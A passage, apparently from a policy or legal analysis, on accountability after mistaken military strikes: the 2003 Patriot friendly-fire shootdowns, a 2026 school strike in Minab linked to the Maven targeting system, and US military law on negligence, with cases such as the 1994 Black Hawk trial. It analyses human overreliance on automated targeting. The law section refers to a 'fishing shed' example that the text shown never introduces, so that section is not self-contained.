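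Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and accused the board of hindsight bias. His criticism is fair about the last few seconds, when the director would have had to realise that the battery had fired, doubt a target that several screens showed, and order an abort. It is less convincing about the order itself, because someone in charge of automatic weapons should know what makes them fire. But someone had combined standby launchers with automatic mode, which meant that an order to prepare the launchers would also make them fire, and the published findings do not discuss that decision.

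White's father, Dennis, a former Air Force pilot, did not want the soldiers punished. He had told Riggs he worried that the Army would make low-ranking soldiers scapegoats for technical problems.

### Who wrote the procedure

If a crew follows its instructions and kills two allies, the instructions are probably flawed. Clearing the crew that shot down the Tornado therefore shifts the fault to other people. Some chose the broad classification criteria or approved rules that let a crew fire based on them. Others taught the soldiers to trust the system's label or sent the battery to war before its radios arrived. The published findings do not name any of these people or propose any consequence for them.

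The British board could not discipline Americans. Its published recommendations included sending its full report to the American investigators and having British liaison officers follow up on what the Americans did. Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado while following its rules, and that no single cause was to blame. This is accurate, but a list of eight causes also makes it easy for each responsible office to blame the causes it was not responsible for.

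McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, complains that most accident investigations stop once they find an operator to blame. The Tornado inquiry went further. McCarthy reanalyses the case with a method that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed to trace how each level of an organisation controls the one below, and adopts Leveson's principle that "blame is the enemy of safety". That principle is good advice for a safety investigation, but an inquiry that leaves blame aside altogether will not establish whether an official who failed to tighten the criteria before the war was careless.

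### Crews trained to trust the system

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert. Vane described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent months observing crews, interviewing staff and reading the boards' classified reports. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports the results and warns against blaming the operators too much.

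Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and training did not cover it. Encouraged by Patriot's apparent success in 1991, the Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. It also cut their training and put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. The boards criticised an emphasis on "rote drills", and the Army's board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

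Hawley concludes that an automated system supervised by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The requirement for human control often meant little more than having someone at the console. He had set out much of this argument in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a technical specialist from the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything. Hawley has an obvious interest in showing that his warnings were right, but the boards and people outside the Army made similar criticisms.

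The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that the problem had never been properly fixed. It also found that air-defence units shared information much less well than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". The board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

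Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's operational testing, said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that joint tests had shown trouble telling friend from foe as early as the 1990s. He argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that if crews could not tell planes from missiles, they needed much more restrictive rules. Iraqi aircraft were no threat by then, so almost anything flying was American or British.

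### What changed

The quickest and most drastic change came after White's death, when the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that this practically removed Patriot from the war, since a ballistic missile may land before the Air Force can approve a shot. No more missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the restriction might have done. A similar restriction was still in force in 2017.

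The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists changes including satellite radios for battalion command posts, better classification software and revised tactics. Training came to include incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught soldiers how to question the computer's classification. For British aircraft, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

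In 2017, Hawley thought these reforms had not gone far enough. Courses were not much longer, and the Army still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became experts. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. The Army had accepted that the system could be wrong but had not given most crews enough practice to recognise its errors.

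### Choices made years earlier

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) instead traces such accidents to procurement, arguing that armed forces often buy software in a way that makes later mistakes likely. Officials and a contractor settle the requirements, the contractor builds the system, and the people who will operate it have little say until the final tests. Engineers call this the waterfall model, because information flows only one way.

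By then, a confusing screen may be too expensive to fix, and developers may not know how soldiers will use the equipment. Even a known fault can go uncorrected. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud because of a timing error that grew worse the longer its computer ran. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. Specialists had already written a correction but did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect anyone to leave the computer running for so long.

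Ding reconstructs the decisions behind four cases from declassified documents, archived discussions among computer specialists, and interviews with contractors and officials. The cases are Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns, the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, and the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which killed ten sailors. The McCain's touch-screen steering controls confused its crew, and the Navy had not consulted its own human-factors experts when it modernised the system. In Kabul, the Air Force scheduled flights with software whose developers worked closely with its users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the developers repaired it within 12 hours.

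For each case, Ding compares the record with what rival theories would predict. One theory, based on studies of "high-reliability organisations" such as aircraft carrier crews, is that accidents result from poor training and weak safety habits. The other, Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", is that small faults in complex, fast-moving systems will sometimes combine unexpectedly. The best evidence for Ding's own theory would be a known fault that more training could not have fixed and that was unrelated to complexity.

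Patriot's IFF problem fits that description fairly well. The military had known about it for years, and training could not have made the Tornado's transponder reply. Ding also cites Hawley's view that the system of buying weapons was the biggest obstacle to safer Patriot operations. Raytheon won a contract in 1985 to modernise the software, but operators' difficulties with its later upgrades became clear only in tests near the end of development, when basic changes were impractical.

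But several causes of the Tornado's loss arose much later. Military planners routed aircraft without considering where the batteries were, and the battery went into action without its radios or Mode 1 codes. The British board does not say whether the Army could have narrowed the classification criteria for Iraq without rewriting the software. If it could, its failure to do so dates from the preparations for war and had little to do with procurement.

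The behaviour of different crews also raises a problem for Ding, who doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information. If Riggs's sources are right, the southern battery's crew saved a pilot by checking the flight data, though they had more time than the crew of the forward battery near Karbala. The day after White's death, the forward battery's screens showed 15 missiles at once. Its commanders had authority to fire but held back because they no longer trusted the system. The equipment had not changed overnight, so the crew's attitude to it mattered.

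Complexity explains White's death better than the Tornado's loss. His death required a combination of a false track, standby launchers, automatic mode and an ambiguous order, and Hawley describes both shootdowns as normal accidents in Perrow's sense. A second simulator might have exposed the problem of false tracks before the war, although Ding accepts that it would have been hard to discover during development. The Pentagon's test office reported in its 2004 review, *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, that it had only one suitable simulator. It could therefore test only one battery at a time and could not see what happened when several radars followed the same aircraft.

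Ding's cases cannot show how much the waterfall model raises the risk of an accident. Three are disasters involving software bought that way, and the only success, in Kabul, lasted 17 days and involved scheduling flights, not choosing targets. The same procurement process also produced a Patriot that engaged all nine missiles threatening the areas it defended, almost certainly successfully. Ding acknowledges that the accidents had several overlapping causes and that the Kabul example covers a single mission. Ding makes a good case that procurement contributed to the shootdowns, but not that it mattered more than training or wartime commanders' decisions.

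Ding argues that military operators usually staff boards of inquiry and prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials, which helps explain who escapes blame. The 1988 report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions the company that developed Aegis. After the McCain collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, while the organisations behind the software faced no consequences. Contractors also have considerable protection against lawsuits.

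Even a determined inquiry would struggle to hold anyone responsible for a software contract signed 18 years before the shootdowns. Many officials would have retired, and each could say that the requirements had seemed sensible at the time. The people who saw the misclassifications in later tests and did not make sure crews knew about them would have a much weaker excuse. Their knowledge was more recent, test reports proved it, and a warning would have cost far less than new software.

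## The investigation of the Minab school strike, 2026

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American strike destroyed an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Investigators had done much of their work by July, but the Pentagon has not published their report. The Vincennes and Patriot inquiries, by contrast, produced official findings that outsiders could criticise. Nearly everything known about the cause of the Minab strike comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

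### The strike and the number of dead

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once been part of that base. Separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Google Earth showed an outdoor play area as early as 2017. The base was a military target. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, later told Congress that the school was on an active cruise missile base, as Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported for Reuters.

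February 28 was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that staff called parents to collect their children after bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. One father fetched his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes later. The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound. The reporters could not verify how many missiles struck the school. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), from a small partisan outlet, says there were two, both Tomahawks, an American cruise missile that Iran does not have.

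The US military soon knew that it had probably hit the school. Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites three unnamed sources who said that internal reviews pointed to American responsibility within a week. The death toll is less certain.

| Who counted | Dead | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor in Minab | 156, including 120 pupils | Crust News |
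| Airwars, a research group in London | 157 to 168, including at least 123 children | Associated Press |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Associated Press |
| Iranian state media, in another version | 182, of whom 168 were children | Cohen |
| Iranian officials | More than 175 | Stewart and Zengerle |

The Airwars count is the most reliable because the group spent months identifying 157 of the victims by name. The figure of 168 children is probably the total death toll misreported as the number of children. Some of the other differences are matters of definition. For example, the prosecutor's total includes an unborn child. Iran's government, which controlled access to the site, also had an interest in the number. Its negotiators in talks with the United States called their team "Minab 168". Boys and girls studied at the school in separate rooms, though many reports describe it as a girls' school.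 The prosecutor listed 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead.

### What Maven did in the campaign

At a Palantir conference on March 12, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the fullest official description of the Maven Smart System's role. Klare reports that, according to Stanley, Maven matched targets to units and munitions and also produced plans of attack, including the direction of approach. Claude is the only language model that press reports name as part of Maven, and its role in proposing targets remains disputed.

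Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects overall and fewer than 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts correctly identified 84 per cent overall. These figures are too old to describe the version used in 2026. They also measure object recognition, which was not needed to classify the Minab building as a military site because the database already listed it as one.

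The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the compound had entered the database well over ten years before the strike. Senator Tim Kaine's letter to Hegseth (Kaine, 2026) refers to "preselected lists of targets" for the opening attack and says the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. People had therefore classified the building as military long before Claude existed. Maven may still have moved an old entry up the list, or matched it to a missile so quickly that nobody looked at it again, but no published account establishes whether it did either.

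### The first explanation: an old record

On March 11, The New York Times reported the preliminary finding that Central Command had attacked the school because of outdated data. According to Human Rights Watch's (2026) summary of that report, officers at Central Command worked out the coordinates using information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still treated the building as part of the base. Investigators were also examining the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which provides satellite images of potential targets. KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, carried a similar account from an American official and a second person briefed on the findings, both anonymous.

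Under this explanation, the Defense Intelligence Agency is answerable for leaving a false entry in place for about ten years, and the officers at Central Command are answerable for using it without adequately checking it themselves. The New York Times noted that staff sometimes fail to verify information in fast-moving situations such as the opening days of a war. That excuse is weak here because the United States chose when to start the war, and planners could have checked a fixed building beforehand.

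A week later, Semafor reported that humans, not AI, were to blame, citing former military officials and others familiar with the operation, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). These sources agreed that the information was old but blamed the people who had overlooked clear signs of a school. On this account, the individual analysts and reviewers are answerable, while the software's developer and the officials who bought it have little to explain.

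*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026), compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and one that killed ten civilians in 2021. The United States called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake". The comparison is a good reason not to treat Minab as a new kind of accident, since the 2015 attack happened before the Pentagon had started the Maven project. But it does not settle whether the software contributed in 2026, because an institution that made such mistakes without AI can make them more often with it.

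### A note that did not reach the database

By July, officials were describing how the old record had remained in the database. The Decoder reported that the analyst's 2019 note, which recorded that the site seemed to have become a school, stayed in a separate intelligence tool. A U.S. Senate letter (2026) from 25 Democrats to Hegseth and Cooper cited press reports that reviewers looked at the site several more times in later years without updating the database. One unnamed official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school.

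The analyst seems to have done the most important part of the job correctly. If the account is right, the officials who ran two disconnected systems share the fault with each later reviewer who revalidated the target. That spreads the responsibility over about seven years and several agencies. Many of those people have probably changed jobs since, and each can say that the official record gave no reason for doubt. A disciplinary board would find it hard to single out one person, but it could still ask who was responsible for connecting the two systems and whether anyone had asked for them to be connected.

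Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedure an analyst should follow to report a concern about a target, and what review must then take place. This is more useful than asking who forgot to pass on the note, because if there was no such procedure, the 2019 analyst could not have broken it, and whoever ran the process is responsible for the failure.

### Warnings that commanders bypassed

CNN's July reporting placed responsibility much more directly on senior officers. Three unnamed sources said the target-development platform contained alerts prompting staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that commanders bypassed them for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The sources said that bypassing the alerts contributed directly to the strike on the school.

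If this is true, the people who approved the strike received a warning that the computer's information was old and went ahead anyway. That would be nearly the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much. It would also be much harder to excuse as an honest mistake, because they had been told of the risk.

No source has given enough detail to show how much commanders could have learned from the warning. An alert that imagery of this building was ten years old, on a site that also contained a clinic, would have been a good reason to stop. But if the same alert appeared on most of the targets in Iran, commanders may have come to treat it as routine. The alerts apparently warned that the information was old, not that the building was a school.

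The New Arab reports that analysts could not update all the information before the attack, but they would not have needed to update all of it. As a rough illustration, if there were 1,000 targets and rechecking each one took an hour, 25 analysts could check them all in one 40-hour week. If only 300 carried a warning, the same team could check those in 12 hours. Real checks can take longer, and new satellite pictures may not be available on request. But the U.S. Senate letter says the administration spent weeks planning the war, and the school's separate entrance and play area had been visible for years.

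### Staff cuts and too much reliance on AI

In September, Bloomberg reported a broader set of causes, citing officials involved in the unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, lists them as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI. In October, Crust News attributed similar findings to the review itself, again citing Bloomberg.

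The cuts affected the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office that Congress ordered the Pentagon to create in late 2022 to help prevent accidental attacks on civilians. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Hegseth dramatically scaled it back. Wes Bryant, who began working there in 2024 as head of the branch that assessed civilian harm, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the office from updating no-strike lists. Bryant is one of the few people with inside knowledge who have spoken under their own names, though as a former employee he may tend to see the office as important.

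An accurate no-strike list could have saved the school despite the false entry in the targeting database, because the two records would have contradicted each other. The cuts removed people who might have corrected the list, but they do not explain the whole failure. Bryant said that staff already knew the list was out of date when he worked there, and the analyst's note went astray three years before Congress ordered the office's creation. It is also impossible to say whether a fully staffed office would have reviewed the school in Minab by February 2026.

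Hegseth is answerable for the cuts. A former Pentagon official, speaking anonymously, called the bombing a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. His responsibility is political, since a defence secretary does not commit an offence merely by reducing an office. Representative Thomas Massie's resolution to impeach Hegseth, filed in September, notes that the strike came after he moved to repeal the military's requirements for protecting civilians.

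Blame for "overreliance on AI" is harder to assign because the phrase could describe several mistakes. Erfan writes that the military relied on the targeting system for work that used to take human analysts hours. The officers who used it may have assumed that a person had already checked everything on Maven's list, in which case they and those who trained them would be most responsible. Or their superiors may have set a pace that only software could keep up with, in which case the fault would lie with those superiors and the officials who replaced analysts with software.

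This conflicts with Semafor's account less than the headlines suggest. People decide how far to rely on a machine, so overreliance is also a human error. The two accounts differ on whether the software made that error more likely. The September version deserves more weight, because its sources took part in the review and spoke after investigators had interviewed the people involved, while Semafor's spoke within three weeks of the strike. But it may suit officials to blame software and critics of Hegseth to blame the cuts.

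It is also unclear how the September findings fit with the bypassed warnings. Commanders may have relied on software to produce the list and then ignored its warnings. That is quite possible under pressure to deliver targets, but no source has described it. Logs showing when each alert appeared and who dismissed it would resolve this.

There is less evidence for these claims than the number of articles suggests. The senators' letter relied on newspapers, and newspapers then quoted the senators. The New Arab repeated CNN's three sources, and both partisan accounts of the review's findings depend on Bloomberg. The claim about the old record has the best support, since several news organisations confirmed it separately and it fits the satellite pictures. The claims about ignored warnings and overreliance on AI come from far fewer people.

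### Whether the strike was a crime

Lawyers broadly agree that the known facts point to a failure to take precautions. Human Rights Watch reached that view on March 12 because the attackers had relied on outdated data. It applied the duty to verify targets as customary law. Such a failure would make the United States responsible as a state without making any individual criminally liable, a distinction Marta Bo's analysis for the Asser Institute also made. Human Rights Watch called for a war crimes investigation to find out what the officers knew.

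A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran went further in September. Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report*, an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, that the mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It rejected the possibility that a missile meant for the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident. According to Crust News, the mission also considered the school "clearly identifiable" and thought the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence".

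The mission is probably right that the missile hit the building it was aimed at, since the leaked findings support this. But an officer who aimed at the school after mistaking it for part of a naval base did not have the knowledge of excessive civilian losses that the Protocol requires for this crime. "Beyond mere negligence" suggests recklessness, which might be enough under the Yugoslav tribunal's reading of the law but probably not under the International Criminal Court's. The mission also used a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would.

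The ignored warnings are the strongest evidence of a crime. If a commander read an alert about this particular site and dismissed it to save time, a prosecutor could argue that the commander accepted the risk of hitting civilians. The case would be much weaker if the alert was general and appeared beside hundreds of targets, or if a subordinate cleared it without telling the commander. On the evidence so far, a failure of precautions is very likely, but no crime has been proven.

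The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible. At a briefing on March 10, Hegseth alleged that Iran was using schools to launch attacks, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. A school can lose its legal protection if it is used for military purposes, but this does little to justify the Minab strike. If the planners did not know the building was a school, their reason for attacking it cannot have been that Iran was misusing a school.

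### An investigation that has stayed closed

After any notable strike, American analysts assess the damage in three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit its target and what it destroyed. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources said the first two stages were complete within a week of the Minab strike. They also said that nobody had ordered the third as of early July, and called this failure to order it unprecedented.

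They suspected that leaders wanted to avoid an embarrassing document. A year earlier, the agency had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and its director later lost his job. Another official told CNN that the command investigation was meant to replace the third stage because it had to be independent of every agency involved in the strike. This makes some sense, since the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the faulty data and would have been reviewing its own work. But the agency could have assembled the evidence without deciding who was at fault.

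Hegseth announced the command investigation in March and said that a senior officer from outside Central Command would lead it, according to Fox 5 DC's *Iran girls school bombing*. The investigators planned to interview everyone from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike, and an official told Michigan Public to expect the investigation to take months. The officer submitted a first version of the investigation to Central Command in April. On May 19, Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to the end" and that he thought transparency was important.

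Choosing an outsider made this inquiry more independent than the Vincennes inquiry, which was led by an officer on the regional commander's own staff. But the report then went back to Cooper, whose headquarters had prepared the coordinates. Any finding about commanders who bypassed warnings may concern officers who work for him. Explaining the delay, an unnamed official said the mistakes went back years and involved several layers of staff, so the military needed to look further. In 1988, the defence secretary ruled on the Vincennes report about three weeks after the investigator signed it.

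Secrecy also limited what the rest of the military could learn. According to CNN's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews, although commanders still bombing Iran could have used them to avoid the same mistake. Safety investigations exist to spread such lessons quickly, but there is no public sign that the military opened one for Minab.

The senators demanded the complete report by July 20, along with a public version and a plan to prevent similar errors. Four days after that deadline, Kaine asked who still had to sign off on the report and by what criteria. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16 warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. At the time of the hearing, Congress still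 did not have the report, which was the only official study of how approval had worked at Minab.

According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported on October 15 that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the November 3 elections at the earliest, though it had been nearly finished for months. If the leaked findings are accurate, Hegseth's office is deciding when to release a report that criticises cuts he made.

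The Pentagon has said that it cannot discuss an open investigation. A Central Command official told The Intercept (2026) in March that it "would be inappropriate to comment". Hegseth said in June that the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right", and in July an official told CNN that the investigation was continuing. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

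Trump's account kept changing. He blamed Iran in March, then said he was not sure and would accept the Pentagon's results. By June he was saying that "mistakes are made", but late that month he told reporters, "I don't think it was us." In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American error might be the cause, but also suggested, without offering evidence, that images of American missile fragments could be "AI generated". The US military's first reviews had pointed toward American responsibility.

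As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the Pentagon has released the report or disciplined anyone. Hegseth is still in office, and on November 5, after voters had punished Republicans over the war, he promised to fight efforts in Congress to impeach him (Stewart, 2026, *Hegseth vows to keep fighting from Pentagon, defends Iran war*). Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and will then be able to subpoena the report. They could impeach Hegseth over its findings, but any discipline for the officers who approved the strike would have to come from the military.

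## What courts-martial and disciplinary records show

If the Pentagon punishes an officer for the Minab strike, it will probably charge them with an ordinary military offence or take administrative action. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, but an American court-martial can convict someone for carelessness alone. Commanders have rarely brought such charges after mistaken attacks. They tried one officer over an attack that killed 26 people in 1994, but the jury acquitted him.

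### Offences that require only carelessness

Three offences under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces, could apply to the commander who approved the strike on the fishing shed.

| Offence | Carelessness that prosecutors must prove | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Dereliction of duty | Neglect of a duty that the accused knew about or should have known about | Three months, or 18 months if the neglect caused a death |
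| Negligent homicide | Simple negligence that caused a death | Three years |
| Involuntary manslaughter | Culpable negligence that caused a death | Ten years |

Dereliction is the easiest charge to prove. Under the Department of Defense's *Manual for Courts-Martial*, the accused must have failed in a duty wilfully or "through neglect or culpable inefficiency". The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces confirmed in *United States v. Blanks* (2018) that negligence is enough. *Article 92 UCMJ Dereliction of Duty*, a law firm's guide, reproduces the further element that prosecutors must prove if they say the neglect led to a death. If standing orders told the commander to compare every old database entry with a recent picture, and the commander skipped that step for the shed, the case would be fairly simple.

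Simple negligence means failing to take the care a reasonably careful person would take in the same circumstances. *UCMJ Article 119*, another law firm's guide, defines culpable negligence, which is more serious, as negligence combined with a culpable disregard for the foreseeable consequences to others. A tired commander who overlooks fish crates in a photograph may be guilty of simple negligence, but one who reads an analyst's note that the shed could be a fish plant and signs anyway because the list is due at noon comes much closer to manslaughter. According to a military appeal opinion published by FindLaw, prosecutors must also prove that the killing was unlawful and resulted from the accused's own act or omission.

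The commander's best defence to any of these charges is that trusting the system was reasonable. American military law is stricter here than the Rome Statute, because a mistake of fact excuses a crime of negligence only if the mistake was both honest and reasonable, so believing the label is not enough. The jury must judge that belief in its circumstances, including the commander's training, the time available and how often the software had been right before. If instructors taught the commander to accept any label scoring above 0.90, and test results supported that threshold, accepting a score of 0.91 looks like ordinary care.

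Following procedure helps the accused in a similar way. A written procedure is the armed forces' own description of due care, so a jury of officers will hesitate to call someone negligent for obeying it. Prosecutors can reply by pointing to a specific warning that would have made a careful person stop, such as an old date on a picture or a known equipment fault.

The manual also distinguishes ineptitude from dereliction. Its example is a recruit who tries hard at rifle training but still cannot shoot well enough to qualify. An analyst who tried hard but had never learned to spot a false label could raise a similar defense. The fault would lie with whoever shortened the training course, but it would be very hard to prove that this person caused any particular death.

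### The Black Hawk trial

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, where American and allied aircraft were enforcing a no-fly zone. All 26 people on board died. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes both the shootdown and the disciplinary process in unusual detail.

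An AWACS, a radar aircraft with a crew of controllers, was supposed to tell the fighters who else was in the area. Its crew knew about the Black Hawks. The F-15 pilots twice reported contacts they could not identify electronically, but nobody on the AWACS told them that friendly helicopters were there.

The lead pilot, Captain Eric Wickson, said that day that he had received a friendly reply in Mode 4, the encrypted IFF mode. Nine days later he testified that the reply had lasted only a second, and attributed it to an "anomaly" in the system. Air Force analysts later concluded that the F-15s should also have displayed replies in other modes, and GAO could not establish why the pilots had seen no lasting Mode 4 reply. After the IFF check, each pilot flew past the helicopters once. Wickson looked for three or four seconds and decided they were Iraqi Hinds. His wingman, Lieutenant Colonel Randy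 May, looked for less time.

The Air Force investigated 14 officers and initially charged eight. Officers from a separate command examined the AWACS crew. They took new testimony and flew on an AWACS, and 48 witnesses appeared at the later hearing. The inquiry into the pilots was much less thorough. Their own wing commander conducted it, relying on an earlier accident report and taking no new testimony. At May's hearing, prosecutors called one witness, Wickson, after granting him immunity for his testimony.

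May faced charges of negligent homicide and dereliction. The hearing officer recommended dropping the charges because Wickson had probably announced the attack before May answered a request to confirm the identification, which relieved May of the duty to identify the target himself. Wickson, who misidentified the target, was never charged.

The officer examining the AWACS crew considered charging some of them with negligent homicide too, but thought a conviction unlikely because the pilots' mistake was an "independent, unforeseeable, intervening act" between the crew's errors and the deaths. That reasoning could protect almost everyone who contributes to a target folder, since an approver's decision always comes between their work and the attack. It is less convincing for the people who maintain a targeting database, because they can easily foresee that a commander will rely on it.

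Captain Jim Wang, who supervised the AWACS controllers, was the only person to stand trial. He faced three counts of dereliction for failing to warn the pilots, supervise two of his crew and keep an accurate picture of the airspace. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Radar Officer Acquitted in Downing of 2 Copters* (1995), he could have spent nine months in prison.

Much of the trial concerned what Wang's screen had displayed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Air Force Captain Free Of Friendly Fire Charges* (1995) reports that a replay from one AWACS terminal seemed to show green dots, which mark friendly aircraft, where the helicopters were. Wang testified that he had seen none, and his radar operators supported him. His lawyer argued that the radar system had misidentified the helicopters and that the Air Force was making Wang a scapegoat for a wider failure. According to The Virginian-Pilot's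 *Captain Faces Court-Martial in Iraq Friendly-Fire Incident*, Wang had already said that he acted in line with his training and "with the tools I was provided". He also blamed the pilots, who had decided to fire without an order from him.

Ten officers acquitted Wang in less than five hours. Military juries do not explain their verdicts, so nobody can tell whether these jurors believed him about the screen, thought his reliance on it was reasonable, or considered the pilots more at fault. A recording of each operator's display would have settled what his screen showed.

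Ten other officers, including two brigadier generals, received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, one of them as nonjudicial punishment. In August 1995, six days after a hearing in Congress, the Air Force chief of staff found that several officers' performance reports did not reflect their failures. He added critical letters to seven records and acted to keep five officers, including Wang, who had been acquitted, out of flying or air-control work for about three years.

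Defense Secretary William Perry said that many officers had been "held accountable", but Kaye Mounsey, whose husband died in one of the helicopters, said that nobody had. Perry counted damaged careers as accountability, while Mounsey wanted prison sentences. GAO found no evidence that senior officials had improperly influenced the outcome, but it could not rule this out because the Pentagon refused to let it interview the officers who made the decisions.

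### Broken orders and honest mistakes

The table compares the Black Hawk case with six later ones. Barisha is the only case in which an AI system is known to have found the target. In the Black Hawk and Flight 752 cases, people acted on electronic equipment that misled them or that they misread. The other four involved little automation in deciding what to attack, and show only how armed forces treat mistaken attacks in general.

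| Incident | Deaths | Machine or sensor information | Most serious known charge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hawks, Iraq, 1994 | 26 | IFF and AWACS radar | Negligent homicide | Captain acquitted; letters for ten other officers, up to brigadier general |
| Tarnak Farm, Afghanistan, 2002 | 4 | Little; pilot saw gunfire | Involuntary manslaughter | One major fined and reprimanded, another reprimanded |
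| Kunduz hospital, Afghanistan, 2015 | 42 | Gunship's cameras and targeting computer | None | Administrative measures for 16 people, including a general |
| Barisha, Syria, 2019 | 2 | Maven detected a vehicle | None known | No known sanction |
| Flight 752, Iran, 2020 | 176 | Misaligned air-defence radar | Criminal charges in a military court | Ten convicted; 13 years for the launcher's commander |
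| Kabul, Afghanistan, 2021 | 10 | Little; people watched drone video | None | No discipline |
| World Central Kitchen, Gaza, 2024 | 7 | Little; people watched drone video | None announced | Colonel and major dismissed; three senior commanders reprimanded |

The five American attacks killed 84 people. They led to one court-martial and no conviction by a military jury.

Punishment was most likely where somebody had broken a clear order. At Tarnak Farm, near Kandahar, the F-16 pilot Major Harry Schmidt saw gunfire on the ground at night, and a controller told him to hold his fire. Schmidt said he was acting in self-defence and dropped a laser-guided bomb, which killed four Canadian soldiers on a training exercise and wounded eight. The Air Force charged Schmidt and his flight leader, Major William Umbach, with involuntary manslaughter, assault and dereliction. Their lawyers argued that nobody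 had told the pilots about the exercise and that the Air Force had given them amphetamines to stay awake.

A general dropped the more serious charges. Umbach received a reprimand and retired. Schmidt at first refused nonjudicial punishment and faced a trial for dereliction instead, but he accepted the punishment in 2004. The general found him guilty, reprimanded him harshly and took $5,672 of his pay.

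Iran also said that its missile crew had acted without permission. On January 8, 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, the crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 as it left Tehran. All 176 people on board died. According to Iranian investigators, the crew had moved its launcher and failed to realign the radar, which was off by more than 100 degrees, so the airliner seemed to be flying towards the city from another direction. The operator could not reach the command centre and fired twice.

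In April 2023 an Iranian military court sentenced the launcher's commander to 13 years in prison and nine other people to between one and three years. These are by far the harshest penalties in the table, but they are poor evidence that the case was handled carefully. Iran had denied for three days that a missile hit the aircraft, and much of the case was closed to the public. Many of the victims' families said the court had protected the senior officials who left the airspace open that night.

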